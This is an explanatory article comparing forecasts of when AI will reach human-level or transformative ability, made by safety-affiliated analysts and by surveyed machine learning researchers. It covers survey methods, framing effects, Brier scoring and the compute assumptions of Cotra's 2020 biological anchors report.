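# AI timeline forecasts since 2020: safety analysts compared with surveyed machine learning researchers

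## The two groups, the milestones and how a forecast is judged

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually the ability to do all or nearly all the work that people do. Many of the best-known timelines come from two groups. The first is safety analysts, who work on the risks of advanced AI and have published their own forecasts, sometimes supported by long reports. The second is machine learning researchers who publish at the field's main conferences and have given their forecasts in surveys.

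Around 2020 the best-known forecasts from the two groups were ten years apart. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had written a report that estimated the computation needed to train a powerful AI by comparison with biological systems such as the human brain. Cotra's August 2022 post, *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave the report's median as about 2050. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a median of 2060 from 289 researchers surveyed mostly in late 2019. Both groups' forecasts have since moved earlier. Cotra's median had moved to 2040 by the 2022 post, and the researchers' median dropped from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

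The dates 2050 and 2060 refer to different events, so comparing them does not show which group had the better view in 2020.

### Who is in each group

A safety-affiliated forecaster is a person or group whose forecast was made within, or funded by, organisations and communities concerned with risks from advanced AI. Cotra is the clearest case, but her date of 2050 was not a group position. She released *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) with a warning that the numbers were "very much in flux" and did not yet reflect the foundation's institutional view. Other people in these communities held quite different dates. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord ran an exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which staff plotted their beliefs about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Their eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord published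 the list only in December 2025, in a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), so it carries less weight than a forecast published at the time. Still, the medians span 55 years, which is a good reason not to treat any single date as the safety community's forecast.

Surveyed researchers are authors at major machine learning venues who answered a survey, even if a safety-affiliated organisation ran it. The largest of these surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), comes from AI Impacts, which is safety-affiliated. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* page lists its grants to AI Impacts under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", including $345,000 for the expert survey alone. Cotra was one of two investigators on an earlier $50,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to AI Impacts. According to the forum wiki entry *AI Impacts (Organisation)*,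 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work, had given it more than $450,000 by July 2022.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, reports the 2023 round of the survey. In that round, 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those the team could reach. The invitations described the subject vaguely and offered $50. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level machines would arrive. So although a safety-affiliated team chose the milestones and the wording, the forecasts came mostly from researchers without that affiliation. Some safety researchers publish at these conferences and presumably answered, but the two groups are separate enough for their forecasts to be compared.

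Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fits neither group's definition, though its medians often appear beside both groups' forecasts. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* suspects that Metaculus users come disproportionately from communities worried about AI risk. If so, the Metaculus median is not an independent check on those communities' forecasts.

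### What the dates are dates for

Cotra's 2050 was a date for transformative AI (TAI). The term goes back to Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where it meant AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra quantified this using the growth of the world economy, which rose from roughly 0.1% a year to roughly 1% over the Industrial Revolution. The economy now grows at 2–3% a year, so for a similar tenfold acceleration TAI would have to be capable of raising growth to 20–30%, enough to double the economy in under four years. The definition assumes that people use the software wherever doing so is profitable, so slow adoption does not by itself postpone the date. This definition demands much more than the phrase "transformative AI" suggests, and Open Philanthropy has complained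 that most people who encounter it misunderstand it, partly because of loose talk about a "fourth industrial revolution".

The surveys' milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is defined by what machines can do, not by economic growth. It is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) introduced this wording for the 2016 survey. In later rounds, respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Respondents were also told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

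Full automation of labour (FAOL) is nearly the same milestone as HLMI, but it is defined by jobs instead of tasks. An occupation counts as automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL arrives when every occupation qualifies. In 2023 the researchers' median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, though one would expect FAOL to come first or at about the same time. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every job.

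Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap. It may be a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the questions changed the answers without any difference in belief. They point to two features of the questionnaire that could contribute. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume undisrupted science. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate may well lead people to give a later final date. Statements of "what AI researchers expect" can therefore differ by 69 years, depending on which question they cite.

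The 2019 survey used a third wording. Zhang and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This milestone should arrive before HLMI because it doesn't require machines to do every task or to be cheaper than people, and it sets the standard at a typical worker. The 2060 forecasts from 2019 and 2022 are therefore for milestones of different difficulty.

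Most recent forecasts are about AGI, which has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level across many domains. "Most" is again weaker than "every". The report also mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although survey respondents were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

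A forecaster can consistently give different dates for different questions. Matthew Barnett, who has worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, wrote in December 2025 that a median of about 2050 for TAI in Cotra's sense was still reasonable, and gave a personal estimate of around 2045. On when economic growth in the United States will exceed 5% a year, the forum post *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* records Barnett's median as 2035–2040. The earlier date is consistent with the later ones because 5% growth in one country is far easier to reach than 20% growth worldwide. The same post gives 2055–2060 for Barnett's colleague Ege Erdil on the 5% question, so the two disagree by twenty years about the same milestone.

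The order of the milestones can also depend on how a forecaster expects the technology to develop. Someone who thinks automated research alone could multiply growth might date TAI before HLMI, because the economy could take off while machines still can't do some jobs, such as wiring a house. Someone who expects physical bottlenecks to limit growth might put HLMI decades before TAI.

### Medians, curves and the calendar

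A median date is the year by which a forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving. It is one point on a curve that gives the probability of arrival by each future year, and two curves with the same median can differ everywhere else. In the surveys, each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year at which the average reaches 50%. They use gamma distributions, which always approach 100% eventually and so can't properly represent the view that HLMI will never arrive. In the 2023 data, they entered "never" as 100 million years.

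The rest of the curve can change the comparison between the groups. Epoch AI set out several forecasts side by side in a 2023 literature review:

| Forecast | Milestone | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model | TAI | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Surveyed researchers, 2022 | HLMI | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |

By their medians, the researchers look like the slower group. Yet they gave the higher probability to arrival by 2030. If the 2030 figure is what matters for a decision, the usual story about cautious researchers and impatient safety forecasters is backwards for this pair. (The milestones differ, as ever, so not too much should hang on four percentage points.)

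Forecasts can also be stated as a calendar date or as a number of years remaining, and which forecast moved less depends on the unit. Cotra described the 2020 median as "30 years from posting, 28 years from now", so the date had stayed the same while the years remaining fell by two. Someone who says in 2016 that human-level AI is 40 years away is forecasting 2056. If the same person still says 40 years in 2026, the years remaining haven't changed, but the date has moved to 2066.

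A constantly receding date is not always a mistake. Suppose someone believes that each year brings a 2% chance of the breakthrough, regardless of what has happened so far. The median stays about 34 years away after every year without a breakthrough, so the calendar date moves even though the belief hasn't changed. A receding date is harder to justify when a forecaster claims to be tracking progress towards a definite goal, since ten years of progress should normally have brought the goal nearer.

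### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over the questions:

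$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. In the example below, two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, predict whether three milestones will arrive by a deadline.

| Milestone | Outcome | Ana | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | arrived (1) | 90% | 0.010 | 99% | 0.000 |
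| Second | did not (0) | 60% | 0.360 | 90% | 0.810 |
| Third | did not (0) | 20% | 0.040 | 5% | 0.003 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.137** | | **0.271** |

Both forecasters were on the right side of 50% on two questions and on the wrong side on one. Ben did better on the two easy questions but scored worse overall than someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

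Good calibration is useful, but a forecaster can have it without knowing which milestones are more likely to arrive. One of the three milestones arrived, so a third forecaster who said 33% every time would match the observed frequency almost exactly and have a Brier score of 0.222. Ana scores better, with forecasts that give some indication of which milestone to expect. Three questions are far too few to measure anyone's calibration.

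In the two curves from around 2020, Cotra gave TAI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, and the researchers gave HLMI 12%. If both arrived by then, the forecasts would score 0.85 and 0.77, both very poor. If neither arrived, both would score below 0.02. Even such an important event would barely separate the two groups, because they gave similar probabilities for 2030. A single outcome can show that a forecaster was surprised, but it takes many to check whether the forecaster's 8% predictions come true 8% of the time.

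People have graded the 2020 report without waiting for such an outcome. Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Cotra's report, argued in December 2025 that its timelines were bad. A commenter in the same discussion, titotal, objected that nobody could know this yet, because AGI had not arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but its evidence is AI progress since the report and forecasters' current beliefs, not the arrival of the milestone. Ord's remark that the 2017 medians "have held up well" is open to the same objection. Seven of those eight dates are still in the future, and the medians have mostly been compared with newer forecasts.

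Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Calibration has to be judged indirectly, from smaller predictions that have come due. The 2016 survey asked about 32 specific milestones, from translation to phone banking. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades the researchers on them, though it notes that saying exactly when AI first managed something is "hard and subjective". The 2020 report could most obviously be judged on its inputs, such as the cost of the largest training runs, but a forecaster may be good at predicting spending and poor at judging what the money will buy. The smaller predictions also came due during one long boom in AI, so a forecaster who underestimated the boom would miss many of them together, and those misses would be largely a single mistake.

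## What surveyed researchers expected, 2012 to 2019

In four surveys between 2012 and 2019, people in AI estimated when machines would match humans at most or all work. The median dates ranged from 2040 to 2068. Much of that range comes from differences in who answered, how demanding the milestone was and the form of the question, so the change in dates from one survey to the next does not show that researchers changed their minds. Safety-affiliated forecasters published few forecasts in these years. Most of these gave wide ranges or minimum probabilities, and they were not clearly earlier than the researchers' forecasts.

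### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers from 170 of the 549 people contacted between November 2012 and May 2013. Müller and Bostrom both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so this survey, like the later ones from AI Impacts, had safety-affiliated organisers. They introduced the term HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) for a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. This is an easier milestone than the one later surveys gave the same name, because it doesn't require the machine to do the hardest jobs and sets no limit on running costs. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing.

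| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
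| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on attendees of the AGI conferences, who gave 42% of the answers. They were committed to the view that the field should return to aiming at general intelligence, so they were probably more hopeful than most. The best figure to compare with later surveys of conference authors is the 2050 from the most cited authors, although 29 people are a small sample from which to generalize about a field. Muehlhauser (2015) also preferred this group in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, because the respondents in other surveys mostly weren't AI scientists, or were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or hadn't been chosen by an objective rule.

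People who think the question is confused may also refuse to answer it, which would make the published dates too early. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check for this effect, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied. Three then answered, and the two from the most cited group gave earlier dates than their group's median. With only three answers, this is weak evidence that refusals did not make the dates too early. The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never", which seven people did for the 50% mark and 28 did for the 90% mark.

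Answers could be far more sceptical depending on how the question was worded and who was asked. Müller and Bostrom reprint the results of a poll at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, where 100 of 123 voters said that simulating every aspect of human intelligence was more than fifty years away or would never happen.

### How the 2016 survey turns answers into one curve

The first ESPAI had a much larger sample of working machine learning researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the team wrote to all 1,634 authors at two leading 2015 conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and that 352 (21%) replied. The team also replaced Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI with the harder-to-meet every-task definition, which later rounds kept. The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061.

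The team arrived at 2061 in four steps, reading the year off an average of many respondents' curves, so any individual respondent may not have given that year.

1. Each respondent supplies three points. Half of them say in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half give the chance that it exists within 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. The team fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a flexible family of curves that starts at zero and can have a long tail into the distant future. A shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$ fix the curve, and the probability of arrival within $t$ years is

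$$F(t;k,\theta)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

   where $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Three answers generally won't lie exactly on any such curve, so a computer picks the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimise the squared misses, $\sum_{j=1}^{3}(F(t_j)-p_j)^2$, where $t_j$ and $p_j$ are the person's years and probabilities.
3. For each future year, the team takes the mean of everyone's probabilities: $\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$. It does this for each form of the question and averages the two results.
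4. The median date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

An example with three invented researchers shows what the averaging does. Carla's median is 20 years, David's 40 and Eva's 200. If each forecast follows a gamma curve with shape 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple, the chance that HLMI still hasn't arrived halves every 20 years for Carla, every 40 for David and every 200 for Eva.

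| Researcher | Median | Chance within 40 years | Chance within 46 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 20 years | 75% | 80% |
| David | 40 years | 50% | 55% |
| Eva | 200 years | 13% | 15% |
| **Mean** | | **46%** | **50%** |

The aggregate median is 46 years, somewhat later than David's and far earlier than the mean of the three medians, 87 years. If Eva's median rose from 200 years to 2,000, the aggregate would rise by only about ten years, to 56. Very late answers therefore make the aggregate later, but each person can move it only by a limited amount.

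Zhang and colleagues use another defensible method. They fit the same individual curves, then draw a single curve from the median shape and median scale. On the 2016 answers, this gives 2058 instead of 2061. The three-year difference is small compared with the other uncertainties here, though a 2024 reanalysis revisited the choice of method.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the averaged curve does not show. The aggregate median was 30 years for respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years for those who took it in North America. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted a person's date. Because the regional gap is so large, a change in who answers could move the aggregate by years even if no individual forecast changed.

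### Two framing effects

The 2016 team put some of its questions in more than one way, and the answers differed by more than most of the changes that people later tried to explain. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the plain medians, without any fitting of curves:

| Milestone | Years until a 10% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Years until a 90% chance | Chance within 20 years |
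|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 10% |
| AI researcher's job | 25 | 50 | 100 | 1% |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0.01% |

Respondents gave much later dates when asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns occupations, than when asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks. The 2023 survey would find the same gap. A random subset of respondents got the occupation questions, and their median for a 50% chance of FAOL was 90 years, against 40 for HLMI. The gap is wider on the averaged curves, which reach 50% after 122 years (2138) for FAOL and 45 years (2061) for HLMI. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median chance within 20 years was a thousand times lower for FAOL than for HLMI. By the median forecasts, machines would even be able to do every task ten years before they could do the job of an AI researcher.

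Question wording also affected forecasts for the same milestone. Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years. Researchers asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. If the two random halves of the sample held the same beliefs and wording made no difference, the second figure should have been about 50%. AI Impacts found the same pattern for most of the narrower tasks and occupations, and had found it earlier in pilot tests on members of the public.

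A plausible reason, though only a guess, is that someone asked for a year may hesitate to write "300 years from now", while someone asked for a percentage can easily write 5% without saying when the other 95% falls. The 2016 team found no clear guidance on which form yields more accurate forecasts, so its 2061 figure gives equal weight to the two conflicting sets of answers.

The effect appeared again in 2019. Zhang and colleagues report that respondents who named years gave timelines 57% shorter, but they treated a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. The coefficient of −0.57 actually means about 43% fewer years. They also warn that the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

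Because of these effects, the apparent shift from 2050 in the earlier survey to 2061 in the 2016 survey is poor evidence that researchers had grown more cautious. Müller and Bostrom had used only the question format that asks for years. The comparable 2016 figure is the plain median of 40 years, or about 2056, and it refers to a harder milestone than the most cited authors' 2050.

### Two more surveys, in 2018 and 2019

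For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people in the summer of 2018 at ICML, at the general AI conference IJCAI, and at a joint meeting on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference. They approached attendees at random and got 164 complete responses, about 40% of the email addresses they had collected. They define transformative AI much more loosely than Cotra did, as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, whether or not economic growth speeds up.

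The questions did not use the term and instead asked what share of the tasks people are currently paid to do AI could perform at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks and would be able to do 60% within ten years. The median respondent also gave a 50% chance that AI systems would collectively be able to do 90% of tasks within 25 years (by 2043) and 99% within 50 years (by 2068). For a single broadly capable system to do 90% of tasks, the median was 32.5 years. Attendees of the human-level AI meeting gave earlier dates than other respondents, as the AGI attendees had in 2012.

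Respondents evidently thought that going from 90% to 99% of tasks would take 25 years, as long as reaching 90%. This matters when comparing the forecasts, because some surveys require "most" tasks and others "almost all" or "every" task.

Zhang and colleagues sent out the fourth survey in September and October 2019, then sent a corrected version in March 2020 to people who had received an incomplete questionnaire. They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 (20%) responded. The HLMI forecast uses 289 of those responses, mainly because many people skipped the forecasting questions. The aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2034, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2107.

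| Fielded | Respondents | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 29 of the most cited AI authors | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2050 |
| 2016 | 352 NIPS and ICML authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2018 | 164 conference attendees | 90% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2043 |
| 2018 | The same attendees | 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2068 |
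| 2019 | 289 NeurIPS and ICML authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |

The rows for 90% of tasks are the hardest to reconcile. The 2018 and 2019 surveys used nearly the same milestone and were little more than a year apart, but their dates differ by 17 years. Some of the gap probably comes from the human-level AI meeting, which supplied 45 of the 164 responses in 2018. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked only for years, which tends to produce earlier dates, whereas Zhang's team used both forms of the question. The 2018 survey also asked about half of all tasks first, so people had just been thinking about an easier milestone. Nobody has tested how much each of these differences contributed. Until they are ruled out, a gap of ten or fifteen years between two surveys doesn't show that researchers changed their views by that much.

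Another survey, by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, suggests that experts were more cautious than interested outsiders. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise it, the median forecast was 2065 among authors at AI conferences, 2061 among a group of roboticists and engineers, and 2039 among readers of an online article about a poker-playing program.

### Did researchers move between 2016 and 2019?

The 2016 and 2019 surveys are the most directly comparable because they drew on the same two conferences. With the same method applied to both sets of answers, the median forecast for HLMI moved from 2058 to 2060, a difference well within the noise. HLMI was therefore 41 years away in the 2019 survey, compared with 42 in the 2016 survey, although three years had passed. Muehlhauser had noticed a similar pattern in 2015 in a chart of published predictions, where the typical forecast seemed to move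 back by about a year per calendar year.

Zhang and colleagues describe the forecasts as stable, which is true of the stated dates. But the new respondents in 2019 were asked about an easier milestone, so their date should have been earlier if researchers' beliefs had stayed the same and respondents had attended to the definition. Either researchers had become slightly more pessimistic about progress, or respondents paid little attention to the wording and answered a vaguer question about "human-level AI". The survey of new respondents can't distinguish these possibilities.

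For a panel comparison, Zhang's team wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. The team could match HLMI forecasts from both years for 49 of them. These people saw the same definition and form of question both times, which removes two of the biggest problems with comparing surveys. The team knew of no earlier survey of AI forecasts that had gone back to the same respondents.

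The panel's aggregate median moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57. The change was not statistically significant. On the main tests, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten if there had been no real change. Splitting the panel by question form shows where the movement came from.

| Form of the question | People | Median answer in 2016 | Median answer in 2019 |
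|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 27 | 47 years (2063) | 40 years (2059) |
| Chance within 40 years | 22 | 22% | 10% |

The people who named years barely changed their answers, and if anything moved slightly earlier, while those who named probabilities cut theirs by more than half. If their beliefs had stayed constant, those probabilities should have risen a little, because "within 40 years" reached to 2056 in the first survey and to 2059 in the second. The drop in probabilities is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.03), but it is one of several tests and involves 22 people. The 14-year change is best treated as a hint that some researchers had become more doubtful, and it does not support the idea that researchers' forecasts were already moving earlier before 2020.

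This makes the new respondents' forecasts of narrower milestones rather surprising. For 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys, the 2019 date was earlier than the 2016 date, even though the 2019 criterion was harder to meet. In 2016 a task counted once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, but in 2019 somebody had to have done it and made it public. The forecast for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, possibly because of progress in language models, and the forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier.

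They apparently did not carry those revisions over to HLMI. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between a person's milestone dates and their HLMI date. For example, someone who expected machines to prove publishable theorems soon was no more likely than anyone else to expect human-level AI soon. This fits the idea that many HLMI answers were quick impressions, with no underlying forecasting model that people could update on news about language models.

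### What safety-affiliated forecasters had published

In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, thought that most survey respondents gave "essentially off-the-cuff" answers. Karnofsky also thought their dates could be too early if enthusiasts were more likely to reply, or too late if respondents extrapolated from past progress without allowing for the new money and people entering the field.

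Karnofsky himself put the probability that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years at 10% or more, which Open Philanthropy later restated as at least 10% by 2036. He considered the figure moderately robust and was highly confident only that the probability was at least 1%. He based the estimate mainly on long conversations with the researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had been helping to list the core unsolved problems in AI. The list didn't look especially long, and none of the problems clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky acknowledged that most of this reasoning rested on undocumented conversations, so few readers could check it.

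On the published numbers, the surveyed researchers' forecasts were at least as bold as that of Karnofsky, the safety-affiliated forecaster. The most cited authors' median year for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2024 and their mean was 2034, and Karnofsky considered HLMI mostly a stricter milestone than his own. The researchers who answered in 2016, just as his post appeared, gave a harder version of HLMI a 14% chance by 2035, according to Zhang and colleagues' recalculation. Karnofsky's "at least 10%" is a floor, however, so his actual probability could have been higher.

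Muehlhauser had been even less committal in 2015, with a 70% interval for HLMI of 10 to 120 years. That runs from 2025 to 2135 and contains the median of every survey above. Muehlhauser added that the interval was unstable and might come out as 15 to 90 years on another day. (The milestone here was close to Müller and Bostrom's, with machines matching the median worker in 95% of occupations at up to 10,000 times the cost.)

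Neither of them published a median at the time. The nearest thing to one is a recollection in the December 2025 discussion under Yudkowsky's post about Open Philanthropy. A commenter who oversaw the foundation's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022 pointed to a 2021 statement that gave TAI a 50% chance by 2060, and said this had broadly been their view for several years before. People can misremember their own past forecasts. If this recollection is right, the person directing AI risk work at the largest safety-affiliated funder had the same median date as the surveyed researchers, but for a milestone that Karnofsky had described as generally easier. That would mean the commenter expected, if anything, slower progress than the researchers did.

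Other people in the safety communities expected AI much sooner. Six of the eight median forecasts for AGI from the Future of Humanity Institute's 2017 exercise were for 2035 or earlier, roughly 25 years before the surveyed researchers' date, though the published list does not define AGI. Also in 2017, Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. Another commenter in the 2025 discussion takes the bet as a sign that Yudkowsky's median was around 2030, while admitting that Yudkowsky had said it wasn't very serious. Yudkowsky replied that the honest position had been "I don't know". The bet was half-joking and about extinction, not the date a capability would arrive, so it would be unfair to score it as a timeline forecast, either for or against him.

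So the groups did differ before 2020 if "safety-affiliated" means the staff at one Oxford institute, but hardly differed if it means the published views of Open Philanthropy. Those published views may also have been a biased sample. One participant in the same discussion recalls a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy, who wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would persuade others that AI was important to get involved in without persuading them that it was dangerous. This is one person's recollection, seven years later, and it doesn't name the speakers. But if such caution was common, the safety forecasts published before 2020 gave later dates than people privately expected.

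## The 2020 biological anchors forecast and where its numbers went wrong

Cotra's 2020 report, widely known as Bio Anchors, forecast the year when an AI project could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take and how quickly the amount a project could afford would grow.

The computation used in the largest training runs grew about as Cotra expected through 2025. Algorithms improved far faster than she expected, and in a simplified version of the model, correcting that input alone moves the forecast date for TAI from about 2050 to the mid-2030s. Nobody can yet check her estimate of how much computation TAI needs.

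### How much computation a transformative model might need

The report measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP. Cotra wanted the equivalent number for a transformative model built with 2020 architectures and algorithms. Nobody could measure that, so Cotra asked how much computation had gone into producing a human brain, the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. The answer depends on what counts as producing a brain, so Cotra used six answers, called anchors, and gave each a weight. The figures below come from Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report.

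| Anchor | What the training has to match | Weight | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | $10^{28}$ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 15% | $10^{32}$ |
| Genome | A brain's computing power, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10% | $10^{33}$ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | $3\times10^{34}$ |
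| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 20% | $10^{37}$ |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | $10^{41}$ |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | 10% | – |

The evolution anchor is a direct count. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, and that about $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any time. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten post gives $10^{45}$ FLOP for this anchor, but the median in Epoch AI's guide is $10^{41}$. The lifetime anchor is also a count, but Cotra adjusted it upwards from about $10^{27}$ FLOP because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because a lower figure would have implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, an existing StarCraft-playing system, had already used enough computation for TAI.

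The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight and use a formula:

$$\text{training FLOP} = \text{FLOP per subjective second} \times \text{horizon} \times \text{number of samples}$$

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times the human brain's computation for each subjective second. The number of training samples grows with the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, at a rate Cotra took from machine learning theory and experiments. The horizon is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Feedback comes almost immediately when a model predicts the next word, but it might take months when the model runs a scientific project,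 and each sample then takes millions of times more computation.

Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty. Technical reviewers also disputed it more than any other part of the method, according to Karnofsky's 2021 summary. Karnofsky gives the example of a model learning to write essays. It could practise writing whole essays, which takes a lot of compute, or it could practise adding one good sentence to an unfinished essay, repeating this until the essay is done. If most valuable work can be broken down this way, short horizons are enough, and training takes thousands or millions of times less compute than the long-horizon anchor implies. Some reviewers thought Cotra gave too little weight to this possibility.

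Combining the weighted anchors gives a very wide distribution with a midpoint around $10^{35}$ FLOP, 12 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used.

### How long it takes to gain twelve orders of magnitude

Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- **Spending:** The largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
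- **Price:** The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after about six orders of magnitude.
- **Algorithms:** The computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, with a limit that varied by anchor.

Effective compute combines all three. It is the computation used in training, multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If it grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the time needed to gain 12 orders of magnitude is

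$$t = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}\ \text{years}$$

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's long-run trends multiply to about 2.5× a year, with 1.4× from spending, 1.3× from price and 1.3× from algorithms. Scott Alexander gives the other two rates in Astral Codex Ten, with 3.6× as the growth Cotra expected and 10.7× as the actual growth. The 3.6× figure is probably wrong, for reasons given below.

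In the full model, Cotra expected training runs to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. With $1 billion to spend at the model's 2025 price of $4\times10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, the largest run would use $4\times10^{26}$ FLOP, more than 1,000 times as much as GPT-3. Spending would reach its ceiling in the early 2040s and could then grow only as fast as GDP. Working through those steps by hand gives a date between 2046 and 2049, three to six years before the full model's 2052. The limits on price and algorithms, along with the 10% weight on none of the anchors being enough, probably account for the difference.

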